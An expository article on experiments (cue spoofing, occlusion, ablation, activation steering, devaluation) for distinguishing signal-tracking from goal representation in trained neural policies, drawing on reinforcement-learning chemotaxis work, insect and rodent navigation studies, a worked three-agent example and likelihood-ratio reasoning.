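# Cue-spoofing, ablation and occlusion experiments for telling signal tracking from goal representation in neural policies

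## Following a signal and representing a target

An agent that reliably reaches a target may be following a signal that usually leads there, such as a smell that gets stronger near its source, or it may have an internal state that represents the target and guides action even when the signal is false or gone. Because both kinds of agent reach the target, researchers must intervene to tell them apart. They can produce the signal without the target, hide the signal partway through, change what happens when the agent arrives, or delete and edit activity inside the agent. Several of these designs come from animal experiments, and they suit trained neural networks well because an experimenter can read and overwrite any value inside a network.

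Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024), in *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated swimmers the size of bacteria to find the source of a chemical. At each decision, a small network receives one number, the change in the chemical's level since the previous decision, and picks one of four moves: swim forward, rotate clockwise, rotate counterclockwise, or do nothing. During training, a swimmer earned a reward equal to that number when it was positive, and nothing otherwise. The trained swimmers consistently reached the source, even in some conditions where the random jostling of the fluid was about as strong as their own swimming.

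The network's design shows that it cannot represent where the source is. It has no memory and only one input, so two swimmers on opposite sides of the source that have just gained the same amount of signal put it in exactly the same state. The tracks alone could not show this, because a swimmer with a map of the dish would also reach the source. The networks also differed in the strategies they learned. About 83% swam forward when the signal rose and rotated when it fell. Others swam forward at almost every reading and rotated only when the change was slight. A few, in small swimmers, did nothing when the signal fell and let the fluid turn them. These strategies produced nearly identical trajectories, and Tovey and colleagues could tell them apart only by feeding each network a range of test readings and recording the probability of each move.

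The difference matters for attribution because saying that an agent believes the target is in some place, or wants to reach it, implies at least that some state in the agent represents the target and guides its behavior (philosophers usually require more). It also matters for prediction because a signal follower and an agent with such a state can behave alike while the signal and target coincide, then behave differently when the two are separated.

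Watching more of the same behaviour does not settle whether a policy follows a signal or represents a target. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that behaviour in one environment only narrows down what an agent will do elsewhere, even if the agent always picks the best action by its own internal model and that model is right about what each action does in the observed environment. In their example, a medical AI has correctly learned the effects of two treatments and is then deployed on patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but favour opposite treatments for these patients.

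Training success has the same weakness. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lies in one corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" nearly always require the same moves. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average score. They prove that if the mazes that separate the two aims make up a smaller fraction of the training mazes than that shortfall (with scores scaled from 0 to 1), a policy that always heads for the corner can still score well enough to be accepted.

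### Policies, memory, and the things that training ties together

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation from its sensors, which may not reveal the whole situation, and then acts. The training procedure assigns a numerical reward, and training is meant to increase the total reward over time. The policy is the function that turns observations, and any memory of them, into actions.

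A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, aₜ = π(oₜ). A recurrent policy chooses its action from a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step using the new observation and the previous hidden state: hₜ = φ(oₜ, hₜ₋₁), then aₜ = π(hₜ). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate approach called frame stacking, in which the designer gives a memoryless network the last few observations at once. Tovey's swimmers use a minimal version of this, since the simulator computes the difference between the present reading and the previous one and passes the result to the network.

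An agent's success can depend on memory. In a simulated drone task in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a memoryless network levelled off at about 10% success with three intruding aircraft, while a recurrent one exceeded 75% at every stage of training and progressed to ten aircraft. Probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity, found information in the recurrent network's hidden state that was no longer in the current observation. This shows that the network has memory, but not whether that memory represents the location of anything.

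Three things outside the agent need separate names. The cue is the sensory signal that normally indicates where the target is, the target is the object or place the agent normally reaches, and the outcome is what reaching it brings. For Tovey's swimmers, the cue is the chemical and the target is its source. Training rewarded them for rising readings of the chemical, never for arriving at the source. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that sees the maze as a picture. The image of the cheese is the cue, the square with the cheese is the target, and the reward for getting there is the outcome. Because the cue and target are on the same square, they are harder to separate than a chemical and its source.

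### Four hypotheses

*Signal tracking* means choosing actions from current cue readings or their latest change, without an internal state that represents the target. *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2025) describes an agent that does this without a neural network. The agent moves along a line, keeps a table of four numbers, and compares the concentrations at its last two positions. If the concentration has risen, reversing carries a penalty of 1 and continuing carries none; if it has fallen, the penalties are swapped. With random exploration switched off, the agent runs uphill, overshoots the peak by ten steps on average, turns round, and does the same from the other side. To an onlooker, it appears to have found the best spot and to be staying there. But on a line with two unequal peaks, an agent that started near the lower one failed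 to settle at the higher one unless its learning and exploration rates fell within a suitable range.

*Signal tracking with memory* adds a stored trace of past readings or of a direction, but still no estimate of where the target is. One example is odour search in turbulent air, where the smell arrives in scattered whiffs and offers no usable gradient. *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (Piro, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained agent that stores the time since it last detected the odour and a running average of the wind direction. It uses these to choose whether to move upwind, downwind or to either side. In a mild wind, the agent found the source in about 90% of trials, compared with between 50% and 70% for a tuned version of a rule modelled on insects, which surges upwind on a whiff and sweeps sideways after losing the plume.

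An agent of this kind can easily seem to represent a target location. When Piro's agent used a wind average taken over a long period, it responded to losing the smell with broad sideways sweeps and backtracking, much as a person might search around a remembered spot. With a short average, it wandered irregularly and succeeded about as often. Neither version stored any position, so an organised search after the cue has gone is weak evidence for a target estimate.

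Signal tracking is harder to tell from goal representation in recurrent networks, because nobody has specified what they store. In *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents to find an odour source, using stretches of experience of different lengths. In one setting, doubling the length raised success from 0.2% to 84.7%. They explain the agents' speed with a geometric model of widening sweeps, in which memory has to last about as long as a typical gap between detections. The model does not require a map of where the source might be, but its fit does not prove that the network lacks one.

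A *target estimate* is an internal state that stands for where the target is, can be wrong, and changes while the cue is absent. This is the candidate for something like a belief. Carbone, Piro and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory pursuit*, wrote one into their agent by hand. Chasing a moving odour source, the agent keeps a probability for every combination of the target's position and velocity and revises them in two steps. It first shifts the probabilities to allow for the target's own movement. Then it reweights them by how likely each possibility made the latest observation:

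b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability that the target is in condition s, b′(s′) is the new probability that it is in condition s′, and o′ is the observation, either a detection or a non-detection. A non-detection is also evidence, since it makes nearby positions less likely. The probabilities therefore keep changing even when the agent smells nothing, and they let it head for where the target is likely to be now instead of where its scent lingers. If the source doesn't move, the first step drops out, leaving the belief state of *Searching for a source without gradients* (2021), which consists of the agent's own position and, for each grid cell, the probability that the source is there.

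Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on problems where they could compute or closely approximate the correct probabilities. During training, the hidden states came to share more information with the probabilities that mattered for the task and less with those that did not. This is suggestive, but the correct probabilities are themselves a function of past observations and actions, so a network that merely kept a full record of its past would also share information with them. The drop in information about irrelevant variables counts against a full record, but a network that recorded its past selectively could also show that drop. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, add a theoretical reason for caution, arguing that a hidden state need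 not represent the full set of probabilities, only the part that determines the best action, which is how future costs would change with a small change in the situation.

A *goal state* is an internal state that determines which target the agent seeks, separately from where the agent takes that target to be. It is the candidate for something like a desire. Some policies are designed to have one. The policy in *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) has the form π(a | s, φ(g)), where s is the current situation and φ(g) encodes the goal, so changing g while s stays the same should make the agent head somewhere else. A network trained on a single target, such as cheese, doesn't need a separate goal state. Its tendency to go for the cheese may lie in its fixed weights, with no internal state that could be switched to change the target.

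A policy can have a target estimate without a goal state, or the reverse. An error in the target estimate sends an agent to the wrong place for the same target, while a change in the goal state makes it pursue a different target, wherever it estimates that target to be. Carbone's pursuer has an estimate but no goal state, because its designers fixed the reward for catching the odour source and gave it no internal state that could be changed to redirect it. A goal-conditioned policy with a full view of its surroundings could have a goal state but no estimate that outlasts the cue. Experiments that specify the goal as a location make the two hard to distinguish, because the same instruction then determines both which target the agent pursues and where it goes. Separating them requires at least two kinds of target whose positions can be swapped.

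### The causal chain and where each experiment cuts it

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door when it does not need to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it still whines, the simpler explanation looks better. The test helps separate the two explanations because it varies whether the owner believes the dog, which ordinarily stays the same.

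For an agent that approaches a target, the constants form a chain in which the target causes the cue, the cue causes an internal state, the internal state causes an action, and the action causes the outcome. The chain also loops, since each action moves the agent and so changes the next cue, and in a recurrent network each internal state affects the next. During training every link usually holds, and an agent of any of the four kinds can reach the target. Each family of experiments breaks one of the four links.

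| Experiment | What the experimenter does | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Produces the cue where the target is absent | Target to cue |
| Occlusion | Hides or removes the cue partway through and leaves the target in place | Cue to internal state, from that moment on |
| Resampling and steering | Replaces internal activity with activity from another input, or adds to it, while the real cue stays as it was | Cue to internal state |
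| Ablation | Deletes or neutralises part of the internal activity | Internal state to action |
| Reversal, omission and devaluation | Makes approach bring the opposite result, nothing, or something that has lost its worth | Action to outcome |

Occlusion and steering both intervene at the same point in the chain, the internal state. Occlusion stops fresh input from reaching it, so any guidance that continues must come from memory. Steering replaces the true state with a false one and leaves the rest of the chain running. When Mini and colleagues steered the maze network by raising a single activation, it often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

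Breaking the link to the outcome raises a problem specific to trained networks. An animal keeps learning during the test and may taste that the food has gone bad. A standard policy receives no reward after training ends, so a changed outcome can affect it only if the change appears in its observations or training resumes. Devaluation also fits the table poorly, because the action still brings the same outcome and only the outcome's value has changed.

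The table omits probes because they do not break anything. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the approximate positions of the agent and its goal from the activity of a language model moving through a grid. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the agent's actions depend on it. Behavioural tests are also limited, as Arghal and colleagues point out, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. Similarly, an agent that stops once the cue has gone may have had no target estimate, or may have had one but been unable to steer by it.

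## What each hypothesis predicts when cue and target are separated

Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Heyes and Dickinson, who argued in 1990 that identifying the mental states behind an action requires finding out how the animal would have acted under other, precisely stated conditions. The hypotheses must predict different actions under those conditions, and a small example worked by hand shows where their predictions differ.

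### Three agents on a line

An agent moves along a numbered line, one step at a time. The target is at position 14 and emits a signal whose strength is 100 there and drops by 5 with each step away. The agent starts at position 2, where the strength is 40, and heads right.

Three different agents could be making this journey. The *tracker* compares its last two readings. It continues if the reading rose, reverses if it fell, and moves at random if it didn't change. The *memory agent* does the same while there is a signal, but when the signal vanishes it keeps going for ten steps in the last direction that raised the reading. The *estimator* has the formula and the source's side built in. It uses the formula to convert a reading into a distance, d = (100 − reading) / 5, which it stores and adjusts with each step it takes.

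With the signal on, all three reach 14. The tracker and the memory agent overshoot by a step, turn back, and keep moving back and forth between 13 and 15, while the estimator stops.

Suppose the experimenter switches the signal off just after the agent has read 70 at position 8. The tracker steps to 9, reads 0 and reverses. Back at 8 it reads 0 again, and because the reading hasn't changed, it wanders from then on. The memory agent runs ten steps to 18, past the target. The estimator calculated at 8 that the target was (100 − 70) / 5 = 6 steps to the right, so it goes to 14 and searches there.

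Desert ants do something similar when they fail to find their nest. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes them running loops of increasing size that keep returning to the spot where they expect the entrance. It also describes wider searches after longer journeys, when errors in their position estimate have had more time to build up. The centre of the search is the useful measurement, because an agent can search in an organised way without storing a position, as Piro's agent does.

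One removal point isn't enough to tell the agents apart. If the experimenter cuts the signal at 4 instead of 8, the memory agent's ten steps bring it to exactly 14, and it looks like an estimator. Varying the removal point separates the two, because the memory agent always ends its run ten steps past that point, while the estimator always heads for 14. The tracker can also reach 14 by chance, and does so about half the time when it wanders randomly for 80 steps from 8.

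### Errors that follow the displacement

Next, the experimenter switches the signal off when the agent is at 8 and leaves it off while moving the agent to 17. An estimator that senses the move subtracts nine steps from its stored distance, which puts the target three steps to the left, and returns to 14. An estimator that doesn't sense the move still stores "six steps to the right" and walks to 23. If it senses only a fraction g of the move, it stops at 14 + 9(1 − g).

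The walk to 23 is better evidence of an internal state than the return to 14. An agent might get back to 14 because of a leftover trace of the signal, a landmark, or luck, but there has never been anything at 23. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues make the general case for this kind of evidence in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They recommend looking for the particular errors and biases each process would produce, because many processes can produce the same success.

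Animals make this error too, and many of them navigate by path integration, keeping a running total of their own movements to work out the way back. In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, researchers moved beetles 50 cm while the beetles were collecting dung pellets. The beetles set off parallel to their usual route home, and the centre of their search shifted by about 0.94 of the displacement along one axis and 0.87 along the other. An early gerbil experiment, recounted in *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, shows both kinds of estimator in one animal. Mothers fetched their pups in complete darkness. When the experimenters turned a mother through 37° very slowly, her path back to the nest was off by a similar angle, but she corrected for the turn when it was quick.

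The memory agent also shifts by the full displacement, so such a shift does not by itself show that an agent has a target estimate. When the memory agent starts at 17, it still takes its ten steps and reaches 27, nine beyond its usual 18. The result in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* is ambiguous in the same way. After experimenters rotated the home cage so that the mice entered the arena from a new side, the mice searched where the food would have been relative to the new entrance. This rules out steering by landmarks on the walls, but a memorised sequence of movements would produce the same mistake.

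Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, went further by predicting the size and direction of the error. They trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, then removed the feeders and let each ant search along a new channel that ran from the first feeder's position towards the second's. The channel walls hid most of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass by a known amount that depends on the time of day. The second feeder had been 4.1 metres from the first, but the researchers calculated that it should have seemed anywhere from 2.3 to 5.7 metres away. The searches peaked closer to the calculated position than to the true one, whether the ants should have underestimated or overestimated the distance. Neither a fixed run in a remembered direction nor a smell left at the feeder explains an error that changes in this way.

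### A false source, and a true one that the agent ignores

If the experimenter returns each agent to position 2, silences the real source and puts a false one at position 4, all three agents approach the false source, so approach alone does not distinguish them. The tracker and the memory agent approach because their readings rise, and the estimator approaches because it reads 90 and computes a distance of two steps.

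The agent's behaviour after it reaches 4 can be more useful. The signal is strongest there, but there is no target. The tracker and the memory agent shuttle between 3 and 5 for as long as the signal lasts. The estimator also stays, unless it can register that the target is missing and treat this as evidence against its estimate, as Carbone's pursuer does when it fails to detect an odour. Leaving isn't conclusive, since a tracker with an extra rule such as "give up after 20 steps without food" would also leave. Where the agent goes next is stronger evidence. If it has found the target at 14 before and now heads straight there while the real source is silent, it must be using stored information.

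Following a false cue doesn't show that an agent lacks an estimate of the goal's location, because the agent may have one and disregard it. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* describes simulated navigators that receive visual input and a signal for the goal's direction and distance. When one of these was sufficient, the navigators often did better by relying on it alone than by combining it with the other, noisy one.

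The experimenter can also do the opposite of spoofing by keeping the cue accurate and making the agent's estimate false. For example, the experimenter can switch the real signal back on when the agent is at 17 and wrongly estimates that the target is six steps to the right. The tracker, the memory agent and an estimator that prioritizes new readings over its stored distance all follow the signal back to 14. An estimator that prioritizes its stored distance continues to 23 even though the reading falls at every step, which neither the tracker nor the memory agent would do.

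Like that estimator, desert ants can keep to a stored estimate of where home is despite a conflicting cue. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, released homing ants half a metre downwind of their own nest, in the carbon dioxide plume that ants normally follow to the entrance. When the ants' path integration still placed home 10 metres away, over 90% ignored the plume and walked in the direction path integration indicated. When the ants had already walked the full distance before release, 97% followed the plume. A rule that uses only the current smell cannot explain this difference.

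Some ants had finished the journey and then wandered 10 metres from the expected nest site while searching for it. Their path integration also put home 10 metres away, yet 70% of them followed the plume into the nest. Homing ants did not change in the same way after waiting in the sun for up to two hours. Spehr and colleagues conclude that whether an ant is homing or searching determines whether its estimate overrides the smell. Varying only the estimated distance would not have revealed this.

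### Two targets

None of these manipulations can reveal a goal state when there is only one target. The next test therefore places food at position 14 and water at position 4, each with its own smell that weakens with distance at the same rate. At position 8, the estimator measures a smell strength of 70 for food and 80 for water, and stores food as six steps to the right and water as four steps to the left. Its goal state is "food". The experimenter then switches off both smells.

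Changing the goal state to "water" sends the agent to 4, and so does leaving the goal at "food" and changing the food estimate to 4. Repeating the edits after the food and water have been swapped and the agent has taken fresh readings distinguishes the two. The agent with its goal changed to water then goes to 14, where the water now is, while the agent with its food estimate set to 4 still goes to 4. In the original layout, the two may also differ on arrival. The agent whose goal is water has found it and can stop, while the one that expected food should keep searching, provided it can tell food from water.

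A tracker might also have a goal state, an internal switch that determines which of the two smells it follows. Flipping the switch while the smells are present makes the tracker change course, but once they are gone, the tracker wanders even if the switch is flipped.

*EVOKE* (2026), a training method for software agents, uses the same kind of comparison. It holds the agent's situation, history and available actions fixed and changes only the goal. At an online checkout, for instance, an agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. When each situation comes with only one goal, a policy can fit its training examples without using the goal.

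In Voegeli's experiment, 40 of the 60 ants trained at two feeders made their first turn on the second feeder's side, while ants trained at only one feeder split 8 to 9. The ants trained at two feeders had evidently stored both places. Since both feeders held food, the experiment doesn't show whether the ants had a separate state for what they wanted.

### The predictions side by side

Writing down each hypothesis's prediction in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. *Taking a shortcut* gives such predictions for fish that had to swim home after researchers moved them in a closed chamber. A fish using path integration should leave at 45°, and one using the positions of surrounding cues should leave at 135°. The table lists each hypothesis's predictions for the agents on the line. The target, or the food when there are two targets, is at 14 in every row except the one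 with the false source, where 14 is silent.

| What the experimenter does | Tracker | Memory agent | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the signal on | Shuttles between 13 and 15 | Shuttles between 13 and 15 | Stops at 14 |
| Cuts the signal at 8 | Wanders near 8 | Runs to 18 | Searches around 14 |
| Cuts the signal at 4 | Wanders near 4 | Runs to 14 | Searches around 14 |
| Cuts the signal at 8 and moves the agent to 17 without its sensing the move | Wanders near 17 | Runs to 27 | Searches around 23 |
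| Does the same, but the agent senses the move | Wanders near 17 | Runs to 27 | Searches around 14 |
| Moves the agent to 17 unsensed, then restores the signal | Returns to 14 | Returns to 14 | Returns to 14, or runs to 23 if it trusts its estimate more |
| Silences 14 and puts a false source at 4 | Stays around 4 | Stays around 4 | Goes to 4, and leaves if it registers that the target is missing |
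| Cuts both smells at 8 and switches the goal from food to water at 4 (if the agent has a goal state) | Wanders near 8 | Runs to 18, having stored a direction for food only | Searches around 4 |

No single row distinguishes all the hypotheses. An agent that ends at 14 after a cut at 4 might be a memory agent or an estimator. Only an agent that senses its own movement will behave differently in the two rows where the experimenter moves it in the dark.

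### How much a result counts

A result favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under that hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this the law of likelihood, and measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(result | hypothesis A) / P(result | hypothesis B)

Suppose the experimenter cuts the signal at 8, allows 80 steps, and records a return if the agent touches 14 in that time. The tracker does this by chance with a probability of about 0.5. Assume the estimator does it with a probability of 0.9, since it may occasionally miscount. If the agent returns in all five independent trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.9⁵ / 0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1 in favour of the estimator. By one convention, a ratio of 8 is strong evidence and 32 is very strong. One failure in the five trials would reduce the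 ratio to (0.9⁴ × 0.1) / 0.5⁵, or about 2 to 1.

If the tracker and the estimator each reach 14 with probability 0.95 when the signal is left on, those trials can't distinguish between them. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, even after five thousand successes.

A better measurement can be more informative than extra trials. Suppose the experimenter records where the agent is at step 80, instead of whether it ever touched 14. The wandering tracker will be within one step of 14 only about 7% of the time. If the estimator is there 90% of the time, finding the agent there once favours the estimator by about 13 to 1.

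The trials also have to be independent. A deterministic policy placed in an identical situation five times will do the same thing each time, so the ratio stays at 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Using five different removal points comes closer to giving five separate pieces of evidence, though five tests of one network still provide little evidence about what other training runs would produce.

In fruit fly experiments, a likelihood ratio that looked large turned out to be close to 1. Earlier researchers had rewarded flies at one spot in a circular channel by using light to activate their sugar-sensing neurons, and took the flies' return to that spot as evidence of path integration. In *Displacement experiments provide evidence for path integration in Drosophila*, Titova, Kau and colleagues (2023) built a simulated fly that leaves scent droplets and has no memory of places. After they adjusted its settings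 by hand, it turned back at much the same points as the real flies, so scent could also explain the returns. They then moved real flies about 9 cm on a sliding sheet, away from any scent. Of 19 rewarded flies, 13 visited the spot where the reward would have been if it had moved with them, compared with 1 of 20 unrewarded flies. Scent would not explain visits to the shifted spot, but it may still have played a part, since nine of the rewarded flies also visited the original one.

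The hypothesis that the agent has a target estimate doesn't assign definite probabilities to results until someone specifies how accurate the estimate is and how the agent acts on it. Without those probabilities, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) notes that defenders of the law generally restrict it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each result.

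*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how much the added details matter. It compares two descriptions of an object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A "device" reacts to the square in front of it and its last move, while an "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. On another path, the object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description fit this path better if the agent had to keep a single goal, but the agent description fit far better if the agent could switch goals.

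The ratio also covers only the hypotheses included in the comparison. None of the devices compared could detect scent, so a tracker following a scent from the magenta balloon could take much the same path and count as an agent, even with no internal state that represents the balloon. Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system can fit the agent description well. They measure how useful it is to describe a system as pursuing a goal, not whether it represents that goal internally.

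### Stored reactions

A long enough list of stored reactions could pass every test that an agent passes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line from it. It passes any one-hour test but, in Block's view, has the intelligence of a toaster. He extends the argument to robots by pointing out that sense organs with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

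The objection also applies to the agents on the line, because a list with one entry for every possible history of readings could reproduce the estimator's behavior in every row of the table. Adding memory to the test does not remove the objection. According to a review of *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*, Suppes argued in 1969 that a model that only learns links between stimuli and responses can approximate any connected finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of internal states) as closely as desired.

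Likelihood ratios do not remove the objection either. A list written after the experiment gives the observed results a probability of 1, so it scores slightly better than an estimator that gave them 0.9. The same problem arose in the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Fletcher and Carruthers, who complained that the rival account, that chimpanzees follow learned rules about behaviour, "predicts" findings only once they are known, by adding a new rule for each.

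The remedy is to fix the list's predictions in advance. Orseau and colleagues do this by averaging over all possible devices. Even their simple device, with 24 combinations of input and last move and four possible moves for each, has 4²⁴ versions, about 280 trillion, so the one that happens to fit the path gets only a tiny weight in the average. The same reasoning applies to combinations of conditions that the agent has never met. If the agent could end at any of 30 places under a new combination and the list gives no reason to prefer one, the list assigns the correct place a probability of 1/30. An estimator that assigns it 0.9 is favored by 27 to 1 after one such test, and by nearly 20,000 to 1 after three independent ones.

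New combinations are easy to produce, since ten removal points, twenty displacements, moves that the agent does or does not sense, two goals and two layouts make 1,600. The list needs an entry for each, while the estimator handles them all with the same subtraction. This comparison favors the estimator too much when the policy is a neural network, because networks don't store isolated entries and often respond sensibly to conditions close to those in training. An agent trained with the signal cut at 7 and at 9 faces almost nothing new when tested with a cut at 8. A stronger test would train the agent on cuts without displacement and on displacements with the signal on, then test it on both together.

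## Presenting the cue without the target

Testing whether an agent approaches a false source did not distinguish the three agents on the line, but it can show what an agent is responding to. In nature, a chemical, its food value and the place it comes from usually occur together. An experimenter who produces one without the others can find out which attracts the agent.

### Sugar without food value

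In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria swim towards nutrients because they sense the energy nutrients give them. Julius Adler tested this idea in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), which is reproduced in Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*. He filled a 0.2 mm wide glass tube with a solution of one chemical and pushed its open end into a suspension of swimming bacteria. The chemical leaked out and formed a gradient. After an hour, he washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and counted the colonies the next day, with an error of about 15%.

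Adler used mutants to remove the benefit while keeping the chemical. One strain had a mutation in each of three genes that *E. coli* needs to use the sugar galactose, and another lacked all three genes. Both were still strongly attracted to galactose. Adler had purified the sugar, so traces of glucose could not explain the result. The normal cells' response peaked at a somewhat higher concentration than the mutants', perhaps because normal cells eat the galactose and so alter the gradient.

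He also found that some chemicals *E. coli* can live on do not attract it. Neither glycerol nor pyruvate drew cells into the tube, although both can sustain them. Pyruvate is especially informative because the cells make it from the amino acid serine, which does attract them. If they were sensing the products of their food, or the energy from it, pyruvate should have attracted them too, but they ignored it even though they consumed it readily. Pyruvate wasn't suppressing their response in general, since they still gathered at other attractants when it was present. Some mutants likewise consumed one particular chemical normally but did not approach it.

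These results show that the cells respond to the compound itself, not to any benefit they get from it. As Hazelbauer (2012) recounts in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, this pointed to a dedicated detection system, and later work identified five receptors in the cell's membrane. When an attractant binds, the receptors' signal changes quickly, and a slower chemical adjustment cancels the change. The lag of about four seconds lets the cell compare the present with the recent past. This mechanism makes *E. coli* a signal tracker, though Adler's counts alone could not have shown that.

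Adler's experiments also left open whether benefit ever matters. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes a soil bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, that, unlike Adler's *E. coli*, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its attractants but cannot feed it. Blocking its use of one attractant abolishes its response to that attractant but not to others. Even in *E. coli*, other researchers saw cells gather at glycerol at concentrations similar to Adler's, and the response to oxygen depends on the cell's ability to use it. The galactose result still holds, since the mutants couldn't use galactose at all, but it does not establish that *E. coli* is indifferent to benefit in every case. The medium in which cells are grown can also matter. In *Chemotaxis Toward Amino Acids in Escherichia coli*, Mesibov and Adler (1972) found that proline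 attracted only bacteria grown in a medium containing it.

Adler's mutants reached real galactose, so his experiment separated the chemical from its food value but not from the place it came from. Making that second separation requires a gradient with no source.

### Odours made of light

Geneticists can make an animal's smell neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that shining light on the animal makes those neurons fire as if the animal had smelled something. Light is much easier to control than drifting odour, and a projector can create a light gradient of any shape with no odour or food present.

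Calabrese (2015), in *In search of lost scent*, reviews three experiments of this kind on fruit fly larvae, which crawl forward in runs and turn when an attractive smell weakens. In one, Schulze, Gomez-Marin and colleagues projected a "well" of light whose intensity rose ever more steeply towards a ring and dropped to zero inside it. The larvae crawled up the gradient, turned back at the rim, and ended up circling it.

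From outside the ring, the slope pointed to the middle of the well, as it would if a source were there. A larva that had used the slope to estimate the source's position would have had reason to cross the rim and search the dark centre. The tracker on the line turns back as soon as the signal drops. An estimator would turn back too if it treated a sudden loss of signal as evidence against its estimate, so the result favours tracking but doesn't rule out estimation. Other evidence also favours tracking. A model that computes the chance of a turn from the activity of the smell neurons also predicted the larvae's turns around real drops of odour. In another of the three experiments, Gepner, Mihovilovic Skanata and colleagues found that larvae based their decisions on changes over the previous 2.5 seconds. When attractive "smell" conflicted with blue light, which larvae avoid, the larvae added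 the two signals.

Adult flies respond to false odours differently, because they use wind for direction. Matheson, Lanz and colleagues (2022), in *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, placed walking flies in small wind tunnels and gave them ten seconds of either vinegar or red light. Flies with light-sensitive smell neurons ran upwind under the light, as they did in vinegar, even though there was no odour source upwind. They searched locally when the light went off. When the researchers turned the wind off, the light no longer produced a directed run, though the flies still searched afterwards. The smell neurons therefore signal the fly to go, in a direction set by the wind.

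Flies might also run because they see or feel the light. To rule this out, Matheson and colleagues tested 49 flies from three control strains that lacked the genetic switch for producing the protein in smell neurons. Under the same light, these flies neither ran upwind nor searched. The researchers also silenced both main groups of smell neurons in 26 other flies, which then no longer ran upwind or searched in response to real vinegar.

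The imitation was still imperfect. Activating the larger of the two groups alone produced a weaker upwind run than vinegar did in the same flies, but a stronger search afterwards. Activating one type of vinegar-sensitive smell neuron at a time produced no significant run or search. An animal may therefore fail to follow a false cue because the imitation is poor rather than because it has detected the deception.

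A false odour can also reveal what an animal has learned. In *Navigation strategies in Caenorhabditis elegans are differentially altered by learning*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) exposed roundworms to the odour butanone together with either food or starvation. They tracked the worms in a continuously monitored odour landscape, recording hundreds of tracks on each of 9 to 13 plates per type of training. Worms trained with food climbed the odour gradient more often than untrained worms. Worms trained with starvation climbed it least, though on average they did not move down it. The researchers fitted a 13-parameter model in which recent odour readings determine how likely a worm is to turn sharply and how it bends its path between turns. The model classified a worm's training from its movements with over 90% accuracy.

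The researchers fitted this model to behaviour in real butanone, and it then predicted how worms with different training would respond when light produced the sensation of odour. This supports the method, since the worms treated light much as they treated smell. A worm trained with food responds more strongly to a false odour, but that may not mean it expects food. In the model, training only changes how strongly recent readings affect turning, and the worm needs no state that stands for food.

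### Separating two cues that travel together

Experimenters can also use light to distinguish between features of a single smell. An odour can reach one of a fly's two antennae more strongly than the other (a gradient) or earlier (odour motion). *Fly navigational responses exploit plume-specific odor motion and gradient cues* (Brudner, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using recordings of real odour plumes. In a smooth plume, the concentration fell steadily away from the centreline, so the gradient was the better guide to the centre. In a more broken plume, wisps of odour drifted outwards, and their motion was the better guide.

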